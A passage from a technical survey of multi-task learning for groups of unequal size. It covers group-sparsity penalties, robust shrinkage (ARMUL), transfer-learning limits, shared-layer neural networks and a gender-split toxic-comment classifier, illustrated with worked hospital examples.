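Li and Li allow unequal sizes. They weight the tasks equally and bound the total squared error in the coefficients by a multiple of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\min}}\Big\{s\log\frac{ed}{s} + r\log\frac{esk}{r}\Big\},$$

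where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group and $r$ counts the coefficients that differ from the most common value for their feature. When most coefficients differ, $r$ is of order $sk$ and the rate is the usual one for the l2,1 penalty. The bound for the hospital is the same as if every cancer had only 100 patients, so it gives the rare cancer no credit for the 9,900 other patients beyond what two more groups of 100 would provide.

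Lim and Kolar (2026), in *Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression*, study a small target group alongside larger source groups. Each group has $K$ outcomes, and the l2,1 penalty links the outcomes. The leading term in their error bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{N}\Big(1 + \frac{\log d}{K}\Big)},$$

where $N$ is the number of cases in all groups together. With a single outcome such as survival, each row has only one entry, so the l2,1 penalty becomes an ordinary lasso and the division by $K$ saves nothing. The small group still benefits from the total sample size $N$, provided its coefficients are close to those of the source groups.

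Lim and Kolar measure closeness by the l2,1 norm of the difference between the groups' coefficient matrices and compare two estimators. One averages the fitted coefficients of all groups. It benefits from the large samples but is biased when the sources differ from the target in the same direction. With only one source, nothing cancels its difference from the target. The other estimator corrects the average using the target's own data, which removes this bias but adds error that depends on the small sample. If the sources are very different from the target, both estimators have worse error bounds than using the target's data alone. Lim and Kolar restore that guarantee by keeping the estimate within a range set by the target's data. Their main bounds allow the target group to be smaller than the sources but assume that all the sources have the same size, unlike the hospital's 6,000 breast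 and 3,900 lung cancer patients.

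## When groups do not share features or coefficients

The two-group example shows how much harm sharing can do. Suppose the 900 people in the majority and the 100 in the minority have very different coefficients, with $D = 10$. The minority's own model still has an excess error of 1.02. A blend that gives each group's estimate half the weight has an error of

$$\tfrac14\,(1.02 + 10 + 0.06) \approx 2.8,$$

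and the pooled model has about 8.2. This is negative transfer, since the minority would do better alone. The half-and-half blend beats the minority's own model only while $D$ is below about 3. The best blend gives the minority's own estimate 91% of the weight and has an error of 0.93, slightly better than no sharing, so the harm comes from fixing the weight in advance.

### Four kinds of mismatch

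Groups may need different features. Suppose a gene has a coefficient of 0.6 in the rare blood cancer and 0 in breast and lung cancer. If the hospital pulls coefficients toward their mean of 0.09 with $m = 200$, the rare cancer's coefficient falls to 0.26, because the mean gets two thirds of the weight. The l2,1 penalty may drop the gene because it has no effect in the larger groups.

A feature can also have opposite effects in different groups. Suppose a mutation makes lung cancer easier to treat, with a coefficient of −0.5, but marks an aggressive form of the rare blood cancer, with a coefficient of +0.5. The shared value is about −0.14, and the rare cancer ends up with 0.08. Pulling its coefficient toward zero with the same strength would leave 0.17, so the other cancers' data have made the estimate worse. The l2,1 penalty avoids this problem because it ignores the signs of the coefficients.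 *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning* (Kumar and Daumé III, 2012) makes a similar point about methods that cluster tasks by distance. These methods would put tasks with coefficient vectors $w$ and $-w$ in different clusters, even though the vectors differ only in sign.

A single outlying group can distort the estimates for all the others. Suppose ten hospitals with 100 patients each estimate the effect of one feature. Its true coefficient is 0.3 in nine of them and 2.3 in the tenth, a children's hospital, so the mean is 0.5. If a squared penalty gives equal weight to each hospital's own estimate and the mean, then, ignoring noise, the nine ordinary hospitals get 0.4 and the children's hospital gets 1.4. The nine estimates are now biased by 0.1, which is as large as the noise if each hospital's own estimate has a standard error of 0.1. *Robust multi-task boosting using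 clustering and local ensembling* (Emami, Hernández-Lobato and Martínez-Muñoz, 2026) describes the same weakness in multi-task gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. An earlier method first fits trees that all tasks share and then adds trees for each task. Every task contributes equally to the shared trees, so an unusual task affects the predictions for all tasks.

Finally, a feature or label may measure different things in different groups. If one hospital records albumin in grams per decilitre and another in grams per litre, the second hospital's values are ten times as large and its coefficient is a tenth as large. Pulling the two coefficients together would distort both, but standardising the feature within each hospital prevents this. A mismatch in the label is harder to fix. Suppose the recorded outcome is death in hospital, but patients with the rare cancer usually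 die in a hospice. Many of the sickest patients then count as survivors, and low albumin may appear to protect them. Neither a penalty nor a separate model can correct this, because the held-back data contain the same mistaken labels.

### The two-thirds threshold

When groups share only some of their relevant features, a joint penalty can need more data than separate lassos. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, worked out how much overlap is enough for one such penalty, $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$, which charges the largest absolute coefficient in each row. They considered two tasks with $n$ cases each and $d$ independent, normally distributed features. Each task has $s$ relevant features, and a fraction $a$ of them is relevant to both. In large problems, the penalty finds the right features with the right signs if

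$$n > (4-3a)\,s\log\big(d-(2-a)s\big)$$

and fails if $n$ is smaller. Separate lassos need $n > 2s\log(d-s)$. The two logarithms are nearly equal when few features are relevant, so the comparison is between $4-3a$ and 2. The joint penalty needs half as many cases when the overlap is complete and twice as many when there is none. It loses whenever the overlap is below two thirds.

The factor comes from shrinkage. As with l2,1, the penalty pulls the relevant features' coefficients toward zero, which leaves part of their effects for irrelevant features to pick up. In a lasso, the pull on every relevant coefficient is 1 in units of the penalty's strength, so the squared pulls in each task add up to $s$, and the lasso needs about $2 \cdot s \cdot \log d$ cases.

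The $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ penalty exerts a total pull of 1 on each row. If a feature has equally large coefficients in both tasks, each gets a pull of ½, and the squares add up to ½. If a feature matters to only one task, the whole pull falls on one coefficient, and the square is 1. There are $as$ rows of the first type and $2(1-a)s$ of the second, so the total is

$$\frac{as}{2} + 2(1-a)s = \frac{(4-3a)s}{2}.$$

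An irrelevant feature enters the model when its chance correlations in the two tasks add up to more than the threshold. The total over both tasks therefore determines the required sample size, and doubling it gives the factor $4-3a$. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features, of which a tenth were relevant, the required sample sizes closely followed this formula at every overlap.

The formula also assumes that a shared feature has nearly the same absolute coefficient in both tasks. If all these differences are larger than the penalty strength, the penalty on each shared row acts only on the larger coefficient. The method then fails below a factor of $4-2a$, which is never smaller than the lasso's 2, so the joint penalty would not reduce the required sample size even with identical supports.

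The two-thirds threshold applies to $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ and not to l2,1, and the distinction matters because a reader could easily take it as a warning against group sparsity in general. The l2,1 penalty admits an irrelevant feature when the length of its row of correlations is too large, so the task with the larger total determines the sample size, rather than the sum over both tasks. If the shared coefficients have equal sizes, each gets a squared pull of ½, and each task's total is

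$$\frac{as}{2} + (1-a)s = \frac{(2-a)s}{2}.$$

This gives a factor of $2-a$, by the same heuristic argument that extended the result of Obozinski and colleagues to groups with different members. Unequal coefficients raise the factor, but never above 2. With independent features, the l2,1 penalty therefore needs no more cases than separate lassos at any overlap. However, it only identifies which features matter to at least one group, while the theorem for $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ covers the harder problem of finding each task's own features.

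### The dirty model

Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi (2011), in *A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression*, respond to the threshold by splitting the coefficients into two matrices, $W = B + C$. The matrix $B$ holds features that many groups share, and $C$ holds individual coefficients:

$$\min_{B,C}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_s \|y_s - X_s(b_s + c_s)\|^2 + \lambda_b\sum_j \max_s |b_{sj}| + \lambda_c \sum_{j,s}|c_{sj}|.$$

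The ratio of the two penalty strengths determines where each coefficient goes. Their theorem for two tasks sets $\lambda_b = \sqrt2\,\lambda_c$. The penalty on a row (1, 1) is then $1.41\lambda_c$ in $B$ and $2\lambda_c$ in $C$, so the row goes into $B$. The penalty on a row (1, 0) is $1.41\lambda_c$ in $B$ and $\lambda_c$ in $C$, so the row goes into $C$. For the hospital's invented coefficients, age and albumin would mostly be in $B$, and gene A, which matters only in lung cancer, would be in $C$.

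With this ratio the method needs $n > (2-a)\,s\log(d-(2-a)s)$. The last two columns below give the number of cases needed per group with 2,000 features, 20 of them relevant to each group. These numbers are rough guides because the thresholds describe the limit of large problems.

| Method | Factor, $a = 0.5$ | Factor, $a = 0.8$ | Cases, $a = 0.5$ | Cases, $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lassos | 2 | 2 | 304 | 304 |
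| l1/l-infinity penalty | 2.5 | 1.6 | 379 | 243 |
| Dirty model | 1.5 | 1.2 | 228 | 182 |

The dirty model matches the lasso when groups share no features and the $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ penalty when they share all of them, and it outperforms both when they share only some. The theorem requires the absolute sizes of the shared coefficients to differ by no more than a constant times $\lambda_c$. Jalali and colleagues add that the required sample size depends only weakly on this difference.

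The factor $2-a$ is the same one that the heuristic argument gives for l2,1, because the dirty model is close to an l2,1 penalty when there are two groups. With $\lambda_b = \sqrt2\,\lambda_c$, its penalty on a row with absolute values $u \ge v$ is $\lambda_c(u + 0.41v)$. This equals $\lambda_c$ times the row's length when $v = 0$ or $v = u$, and exceeds it by at most 8% otherwise. Jalali and colleagues say that block penalties such as $\ell_1/\ell_q$ push the coefficients in a row toward nearly identical values, but this is true of $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ and not of l2,1. Their experiments compare the dirty model only with the lasso and the $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ penalty, so they don't show a gain over l2,1. With more groups the dirty model and l2,1 can differ more, because the analyst can set $\lambda_b/\lambda_c$ anywhere between 1 and the number of groups.

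One of these experiments used images of handwritten digits, with 649 features and one task per digit. With 10 training images of each digit, the average error was 8.6% for the dirty model, 9.9% for $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ and 10.8% for the lasso. With 40 images of each digit, the errors were 2.2%, 3.2% and 2.8%, respectively, so the strict joint penalty, $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$, now did worse than the lasso. All ten tasks used the same images and had equal amounts of data, so this experiment provides little evidence about groups of people.

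The matrix $C$ keeps the larger groups from forcing a small group's own features out of the model. But those features must still pass a lasso threshold on the small group's data alone, so they are no easier to find than with a separate lasso.

### Learning which groups belong together

A dirty model still treats all groups alike. If the hospital had several blood cancers and several solid tumours, the two families might each have their own set of relevant features. *Learning task structure via sparsity grouped multitask learning* estimates clusters of tasks together with the coefficients and applies an l2,1 penalty within each cluster. Simply adding up the clusters' penalties doesn't work. A row's length is never greater than the sum of the lengths of its parts, so merging clusters can't raise the total, and a single cluster containing all the tasks always has the lowest total.

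The paper therefore squares each cluster's penalty before adding. If two tasks each use a different single feature with a coefficient of 1, the penalty is $2^2 = 4$ in one cluster and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ in two, so separating them lowers it. Squaring can also separate tasks that belong together. For two tasks with coefficients (1, 2) and (2, 1) on the same two features, the penalty is 20 in one cluster and 18 in two. The paper adds a term that encourages tasks to have similar memberships, which keeps the clusters from becoming too fragmented.

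Kumar and Daumé III let clusters overlap. They write the coefficient matrix as $W = LS$, where the columns of $L$ are a few latent tasks and each column of $S$ contains the weights that one group gives them. A penalty on the absolute values in $S$ makes each group use only some latent tasks, so groups share as much as their lists overlap:

$$\min_{L,S}\ \sum_s L_s(L\,s_s) + \mu\|S\|_1 + \lambda\|L\|_F^2.$$

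Here $s_s$ is the column of $S$ for group $s$, and $\|L\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries of $L$. Groups with coefficients $w$ and $-w$ can share one latent task, with weights 1 and −1. With three latent tasks, we would need to estimate three weights for the rare cancer rather than 2,000 coefficients, if the larger groups' data determine the latent tasks well.

The objective isn't convex, so the algorithm finds only a local minimum, and the result depends on the starting point. To initialize $L$, the algorithm fits a separate model for every task and takes the main directions among the resulting coefficient vectors. A small group's noisy vector counts as much as any other at this stage. On four real data sets, the method did as well as or better than two related methods, one that assumes a single shared subspace and one that assumes a separate subspace for each disjoint cluster of tasks.

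An analyst can also measure directly which groups gain from training together. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2023), in *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction*, trained neural networks for every pair of tasks in four benchmarks, where the tasks were 139 schools, 35 molecules, 29 minefields and 42 patients with Parkinson's disease. The schools alone gave 9,591 pairs. The best predictors of the gain included the distances between the two tasks' cases, the variance of the outcomes and the shape of the learning curves from separate training. For larger sets of tasks, the average gain over all pairs in the set was one of the best predictors. Ayman and colleagues then used such predictions to search for good groupings without training a model for each candidate.

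Their measure of gain is the reduction in the summed loss of the tasks, which can hide harm to one of them. Suppose separate models have losses of 0.30 in one group and 0.40 in another, and joint training changes these to 0.20 and 0.45. The summed loss falls from 0.70 to 0.65, a gain of 7%, although the second group is worse off.

Emami and colleagues cluster tasks by how well their models work on each other's data. They train boosted trees for each task, test each model on all the other tasks, and convert the errors into similarities. They start with each task in its own cluster, repeatedly merge the most similar clusters, and train a joint set of trees within each final cluster. An earlier robust version of multi-task boosting could only separate outlying tasks from the rest, while this method allows several clusters. They report that it recovers the true clusters in synthetic data and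 consistently outperforms separate, pooled and earlier multi-task models on real and synthetic benchmarks.

Comparing errors is harder when a group is small. In the two-group example with identical true coefficients, the minority's own linear model has an average squared error of about 2.02 on people from the majority, compared with 1.06 for the majority's own model. This gap comes entirely from noise in the minority's estimate, but it could be mistaken for a difference between the groups. Testing the majority's model on the minority is more informative, because the error is about 1.06 if the groups are identical and 11.06 if $D = 10$.

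### Shrinkage with a limited pull

Clustering methods have to decide which groups are similar. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, instead limit how far any group's estimate can move away from its own data. In the notation of the shared-and-specific model, the basic version of their method, ARMUL, solves

$$\min_{w_0, v_1, \dots, v_k}\ \sum_s n_s\Big[L_s(w_0 + v_s) + \lambda_s\|v_s\|\Big], \qquad \lambda_s = \gamma\sqrt{d/n_s}.$$

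Apart from the weights, ARMUL differs from Evgeniou and Pontil's 2004 method only in that it doesn't square the length $\|v_s\|$. The l2,1 penalty also uses unsquared lengths, but of rows, whereas ARMUL uses the length of each group's column of departures. A group whose data agree well enough with the shared vector has a departure of exactly zero, so it uses the shared vector. The constant $\gamma$ is the same for all groups, so the analyst tunes only one number.

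An unsquared penalty pulls a group toward the shared vector with constant strength, while a squared penalty pulls harder the farther away the group is. In the ten-hospital example, suppose the loss is half the squared distance from each hospital's own estimate and the unsquared penalty has strength $\lambda = 0.3$. The children's hospital then raises the shared value from 0.3 to only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the plain mean. The nine other hospitals all get 0.33, and the children's hospital gets 2.0, 0.3 below its own estimate.

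The same limit applies in the two-group example. Under the earlier squared-error approximation, an estimate can move by at most $\lambda_s/2$ from the group's own. With $\gamma = 2$ this is 0.71 for the minority. The table treats the distance between the two fitted vectors as fixed at its typical value:

| $D$ | Half-and-half blend | ARMUL, $\gamma = 2$ | Own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
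| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2.77 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 40 | 10.27 | 1.30 | 1.02 |

Sharing can still increase the minority's error, but never above about 1.52, however large $D$ is. The majority's error rises by less than 0.01.

#### The guarantee

Duan and Wang state their main theorem for $k$ groups of $n$ cases each. It assumes that all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the groups have true coefficient vectors within a distance $\delta$ of some common point. The other groups can be anywhere. With a suitable penalty strength and with high probability, the squared error of the coefficients, averaged over groups, is at most of order

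$$\frac{d}{kn} + \min\Big\{\delta^2, \frac{d}{n}\Big\} + \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the error of a pooled model when all groups are identical. The second is the cost of the differences between similar groups, which never exceeds the error of separate models. The third is the cost of the outlying groups. The penalty strength doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$, so the analyst needn't know them. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it uses the true $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

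The theorem bounds each group's error as well as the average. An outlying group's coefficient error is at most a constant times the penalty strength. This bound has the same order as the error of a model fitted to that group alone.

The number of cases per group must exceed a multiple of $d$ times logarithmic factors, which rules out 100 patients with 2,000 features. Duan and Wang leave sparse, high-dimensional problems to future work. The constants may also be large. For estimating a single coefficient, their theorem sets $\lambda = 6\sqrt{2(\log k + t)/n}$ with $t \ge 2$, which is at least about 1.76 for the ten hospitals. At 1.76, the children's hospital would get a coefficient of 0.54 instead of 2.3. In their experiments, Duan and Wang choose the constant by cross-validation.

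When group sizes differ, the condition on outliers weights each outlying group by $\sqrt{n_s}$. For the hospital, the quantity that replaces $\varepsilon$ is 0.08 if the rare cancer is the outlier and 1.2 if breast cancer is. The theorem requires this quantity to be below 1, so it covers the first case, if the loss is regular enough, but not the second. The limit on how far an estimate moves still protects the rare cancer in both cases, but when the largest group is the outlier, the theorem no longer guarantees that the rare cancer gains from lung cancer's data.

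An analyst also can't compute the bound from the data, because the error in estimating $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for a single coefficient, which is as large as the error the bound describes.

#### A test with 30 people

Duan and Wang also combine their penalty with other assumptions about the groups. In the clustered version, each group has a departure from the centre of its cluster rather than from a single shared vector. In the low-rank version, it departs from a combination of a few latent vectors, as in the model of Kumar and Daumé III. They tested all versions on recordings from smartphones that 30 volunteers wore at the waist. Each volunteer was a task, and the models had to distinguish sitting from five other activities. Separate models had an error rate of 1.95%, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The others had these rates:

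| Assumption about the groups | Imposed strictly | With a limited pull (ARMUL) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared vector | 3.48% | 1.12% |
| Clusters | 2.15% | 0.84% |
| A few latent vectors | 1.30% | 0.80% |

Strict pooling and strict clustering did worse than separate models, but both outperformed them once each person's model could depart from the shared structure. The volunteers had between 225 and 328 training cases each, so this experiment tests differences between people, not in group size. The theorem for clustered groups also assumes that no cluster is much smaller than the others, so it doesn't cover a rare group that forms its own cluster.

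### A limit on adaptive methods

ARMUL's guarantee of a gain assumes that most groups lie close together. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. They study yes-or-no outcomes in a setting that seems ideal for sharing, where the same classifier is best for every group. Groups can still differ in how much their data reveal about that classifier. For example, if the best rule is a cut-off on a blood test, a group with many people near the cut-off helps to locate it, while a group with almost everyone far from it hardly helps.

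The transfer exponent $\rho$ measures how well data from a source group help in a target group. For any classifier $h$ in the family, the excess error in the target group is at most a constant times the excess error in the source group to the power $1/\rho$. Up to constants, $n$ cases from the source help as much as $n^{1/\rho}$ cases from the target. With $\rho = 2$, 10,000 people from a large group help about as much as 100 from the small one, and with $\rho = 4$, about as much as 10. The exponent can differ in the two directions, so group A's data may help group B more than B's data help A, and the best way to combine the data may differ between the groups.

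Pooling can fail even in this setting. In the noisiest case, Hanneke and Kpotufe construct two groups for which a pooled classifier has an expected excess error of at least 1/4 in the small group whenever $n_{\text{small}}^2 \le n_{\text{large}}/8$. If the small group has 100 people, this condition holds once the large group has at least 80,000. A classifier trained on the small group alone has an excess error of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{small}}}$, and the pooled one works well in the large group. If the large group's outcomes are nearly coin flips, chance may favour the wrong classifier by about $\sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 283$ cases, which outweighs the evidence from 100 people. When the outcomes contain little noise, however, pooling is close to the best possible method for every group.

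The no-free-lunch theorem concerns a target group with $n_{\text{target}}$ cases and a very large number of other groups with $n$ cases each. Some of these groups are informative about the target and many are not, but their data look alike. Unless the noise is low, no method that uses only the data can guarantee an excess error below a constant times

$$n_{\text{target}}^{-1/(2-\beta)},$$

where $\beta$ runs from 0 for the noisiest outcomes to 1 for the least noisy. This is the rate that the target group could achieve alone, so the other groups' data guarantee nothing. Yet if the analyst knows the order of the groups from most to least informative, the error can be as small as desired once there are enough groups.

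The theorem is about many small groups. For $\beta = 0.5$ it covers only groups of one or two cases, though for $\beta = 0$ the groups can have any size. With a single source group, some method can always adapt to an unknown $\rho$. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that adaptation is possible when a fixed fraction of the groups, such as half, is close to the target. This agrees with Duan and Wang's result that their method improves on separate models when most groups are similar and has roughly the same error as separate models when they aren't.

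The method that uses the ranking has three steps:

1. Pool the target's data with those of the closest group, then the two closest, and so on.
2. For each pool, keep every classifier whose error isn't clearly higher than that of the best one on that pool.
3. Return a classifier that survives in every pool.

The ranking doesn't have to be exact, because the error bound stays nearly the same if the analyst swaps two groups that are about equally informative, or two that are both inside or both outside the best pool. For the rare blood cancer, a doctor might rank other blood cancers first and solid tumours last without knowing how similar any of them are.

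## Neural networks with shared layers and group-specific parts

A neural network computes features of its own in one or more hidden layers and makes its prediction from those features. Groups that train a network together can share the features and still weight them differently. In the simplest design, a shared trunk computes the features $\phi(x)$, and each group has its own output head, a short vector $h_s$:

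$$f_s(x) = h_s \cdot \phi(x).$$

If the trunk is one linear layer, $\phi(x) = Bx$, then group $s$ has the coefficients $w_s = B^\top h_s$. This is the model of Kumar and Daumé III, where the rows of $B$ are the latent tasks. Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function after each layer, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

### Which weights learn only from the small group

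Suppose the hospital's network has one shared layer of 50 neurons, each of which computes one feature. Leaving out intercepts, this layer has 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 weights, which are fitted to all 10,000 patients. The rare cancer's head has 50 weights, which are fitted directly to only that cancer's 100 patients. If the shared layer is fixed and its features are independent and normally distributed, a least-squares head has the same excess error as the minority's own linear model in the two-group example, about 1.02 with 50 neurons and 0.11 with 10. A narrow shared layer therefore reduces overfitting on a small group, as long as it can still represent the features needed to make predictions for that group.

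An adapter is a small set of extra weights for a large model whose weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix $W$ by $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. A rank-16 LoRA update to a 768 × 768 matrix has 24,576 weights, about 4% of the matrix's 589,824. Each group's adapter is trained on that group's data, while the underlying model may have been trained without any data from the group.

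Fine-tuning starts from the pooled network and continues training on one group, so every weight can change to fit the 100 patients. Analysts limit the overfitting by stopping early, taking small steps or penalising the distance from the starting values. This penalty again pulls the weights toward a shared vector.

| Design | Learned from all groups | Learned from the small group alone |
|---|---|---|
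| Shared trunk, one head per group | the trunk | its head |
| Adapter on a fixed model | the model underneath | its adapter |
| Fine-tuning the pooled network | the starting value of every weight | every change from those values |
| New head on a frozen trunk | the trunk | its head |

### Weight decay as a penalty on neurons

Most networks are trained with weight decay, a squared penalty on all weights. In a linear model with one vector per group, this penalty doesn't link the groups. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) explains that it does link them when they share a layer.

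Take a ReLU neuron with input weights $u$ and output weights $v = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$, one for each group's head. Doubling $u$ and halving $v$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so training can choose the scale that makes the penalty smallest. Weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2)$, which is smallest when $u$ and $v$ have equal length, and then equals $\lambda\|u\|\|v\|$. If we rescale every neuron so that $\|u\| = 1$, the total over all neurons is

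$$\lambda\sum_j \|v_j\|.$$

This is the l2,1 penalty with neurons in place of features. For example, a neuron with $\|u\| = 1$ and $v = (3, 4)$ has a weight-decay penalty of $13\lambda$ before rescaling and $5\lambda$ after, where 5 is the length of $v$.

The result holds for activations that scale with their input, such as the ReLU, and for networks that exactly minimise the training objective. The argument doesn't depend on the choice of loss, so it also covers groups of people, where each case has a label for only one head. The earlier results on unequal group sizes should therefore roughly carry over. If every patient counts equally, a neuron that helps only the rare cancer must reduce the loss on that cancer, which has 1% of the total weight, by enough to offset the neuron's penalty.

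Shenouda and colleagues also prove that if two neurons have nearly the same input weights and feed separate sets of outputs, replacing them with one neuron that feeds both sets lowers the training objective. How close the input weights must be depends on the data and the penalty strength.

In a simulation, networks of 150 ReLU neurons were trained on 50 cases with two features and three outputs. A random network of five neurons had generated the outputs. After two million steps, the network trained with weight decay had 5 active neurons, all shared across the outputs. The network trained with a penalty on absolute values had 85 active neurons, and the one trained without a penalty had 130.

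Ordinary training may stop far from this solution. In AlexNet, an image classifier trained with weight decay, the paper's compression method reduced the last hidden layer from 4,096 neurons to 555. The training loss and test accuracy hardly changed, but the network's sum of squared weights fell from 1,141 to 961, so the original network had not reached the minimum that the theory describes.

### Joint training and fine-tuning

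Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, compare a network trained jointly on two tasks with one trained on a large task and then fine-tuned on a small one. Their simplest model is a linear network in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. Among all solutions that fit both data sets exactly, the one with the smallest squared weights also minimises

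$$2\sum_j \sqrt{\beta_{j,\text{large}}^2 + \beta_{j,\text{small}}^2},$$

which is twice the l2,1 penalty. For fine-tuning, they reset the second layer's weights to a value $\gamma$ after the first stage. Training on the small task then selects the exact fit that minimises

$$\sum_j a_j\, q\!\left(\frac{2\beta_{j,\text{small}}}{a_j}\right), \qquad a_j = |\beta_{j,\text{large}}| + \gamma^2,$$

where $q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}(z/2)$. A feature with a large coefficient in the large task has a cost of about $\beta_{j,\text{small}}^2/a_j$, so reusing it is cheap. The cost of a feature that the large task didn't use grows almost in proportion to $|\beta_{j,\text{small}}|$, like a lasso penalty, so the network adds few new ones.

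The table shows the cost of giving the small task a coefficient of 1, with $\gamma^2 = 0.001$. Only ratios within a column matter.

| Coefficient in the large task | Joint training, added cost | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 13.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under joint training, the penalty on a new feature is 2.4 times the penalty on a feature with a coefficient of 1. Under fine-tuning, it is 14 times. In this model, fine-tuning therefore makes it harder than joint training does for a small group to acquire its own feature.

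When two tasks need similar but not identical features, joint training of a network with a ReLU layer can either share a neuron exactly or use two neurons, while fine-tuning can slightly rotate an existing neuron's weight vector. In simulations where the two tasks' features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, fine-tuning outperformed separate training, but joint training did so only when the small task had few cases. When the features were identical, joint training outperformed fine-tuning in small samples.

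The theory assumes that the network fits the training data exactly, so the results don't cover fine-tuning that stops early. For 100 patients with noisy outcomes, an exact fit would be overfitting. The fine-tuning formula also assumes tiny initial weights and squared error. For joint training, the smallest-weights solution only approximates what gradient descent finds.

Lippl and Lindsey also tested deep networks on an image data set, with two of its categories as the small task and the other 98 as the large task. Multi-task learning and fine-tuning both improved on separate training for a convolutional network, but only fine-tuning did for a vision transformer.

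### When the shared layer is too narrow

Li and Oymak (2023), in *On the Fairness of Multitask Representation Learning*, analyse what happens when a few tasks need features that the other tasks don't. They consider $T_{\text{maj}}$ majority tasks and $T_{\text{min}}$ minority tasks, each with $N$ cases and $d$ inputs. The majority's coefficient vectors lie in an $r_0$-dimensional space and the minority's in an orthogonal $r_1$-dimensional space, so features useful to one group don't help the other. A shared linear layer with $R$ dimensions feeds one head per task, and all tasks have equal weight.

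Suppose the layer has room only for the majority, so $R = r_0$. With unlimited data and true coefficient vectors of length 1, the excess errors satisfy

$$\text{majority} \le \kappa_0\frac{T_{\text{min}}}{T_{\text{maj}}}, \qquad \text{minority} \ge 1 - \kappa_1\frac{T_{\text{min}}}{T_{\text{maj}}}.$$

A model that predicts zero for everyone has an excess error of 1. The constants depend on how evenly the tasks spread over their dimensions. If the spread is perfectly even and $r_0 = r_1$, both constants are 1. With 100 majority and 10 minority tasks, the majority's error is then at most 0.1 and the minority's at least 0.9.

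The best layer keeps the directions in which the coefficient vectors have the largest total squared length. If each side's vectors are spread evenly over its eight dimensions, that total is 12.5 per direction for the majority and 1.25 for the minority, so the layer keeps only the majority's eight directions. Giving the minority tasks more weight could change which directions the layer keeps, but it can still keep only eight of the sixteen. With this even spread, the two sides' errors add up to at least 1, whatever the weights.

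If the layer has room for both sides, $R = r_0 + r_1$, and each task has at least on the order of $d$ cases, the minority's excess error is with high probability at most of order

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{dR + TR + \log(1/\delta)}{N\,T_{\text{min}}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of tasks and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The corresponding bound for training the minority tasks by themselves is smaller by a factor of about $\frac{(T+d)R}{(T_{\text{min}}+d)\,r_1}$. In the setting of the simulation below, this factor is 6.8. The joint bound is pessimistic, because it attributes the entire average error to the minority.

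The simulation used 32 inputs, $r_0 = r_1 = 8$, and 100 majority and 10 minority tasks. With an eight-dimensional layer, the minority's error stayed above 1 even as the number of cases per task rose from 5 to 100. The error averaged over all 110 tasks was only about 0.1, which hid the minority's high error. With 40 cases per task and equal numbers of tasks in the two groups, the errors were about equal and below 1. The minority's error reached 1 once the majority had more than five times as many tasks.

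With 16 dimensions, the errors for both the majority and the minority approached zero. The minority did about as well as in separate training, and adding majority tasks didn't hurt it. The outcomes had no noise, though, so the simulation doesn't test the noise term in the bound.

In this paper, a "minority" is a small set of tasks, each with as many cases as any other task. The situation resembles 100 city hospitals and 10 rural ones of equal size, rather than one cancer with few patients. The hospital's three cancers have only three coefficient vectors, so any linear shared layer with at least three dimensions can represent them all. The paper's mechanism still applies when a shared layer is too narrow. The layer mostly captures whatever contributes most to the loss, and a group of 100 patients contributes little unless the analyst gives it more weight.

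### Toxic posts about men and women

*Same Same, But Different* (Gupta, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network with a shared trunk and demographic branches to detect toxic online comments. It groups posts by the gender of the people they are about. The training data were 48,588 posts: 22,149 about women, 15,305 about men and 11,134 about both. About 15% of all the posts were toxic.

A fixed language model, DistilBERT, turned each post into a vector of numbers. A shared layer of 512 neurons fed three branches, one for all posts, one for posts about men and one for posts about women. The shared layer has 393,728 weights and each branch has 73,985. Together, the shared layer and three branches have 56% fewer weights than three separate networks would.

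Ordinary multi-task training needs a label for every branch, so it labels a post about men non-toxic for the women's branch. Based on the paper's counts, 2,539 toxic posts about men alone enter the women's branch as non-toxic examples, alongside 4,560 posts correctly labelled toxic. The paper proposes a conditional version that computes each branch's loss only on the posts relevant to that branch.

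The table gives recall (the percentage of toxic posts that the model found) and precision (the percentage of flagged posts that were toxic). The cross-stitch model has separate networks that exchange information between layers.

| Model | Recall, men | Recall, women | Precision, men | Precision, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 23.8 | 23.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 |
| Cross-stitch | 13.3 | 4.6 | 67.0 | 69.1 |
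| Ordinary multi-task | 4.2 | 2.8 | 47.7 | 46.7 |
| Conditional multi-task | 28.7 | 31.2 | 55.9 | 53.7 |

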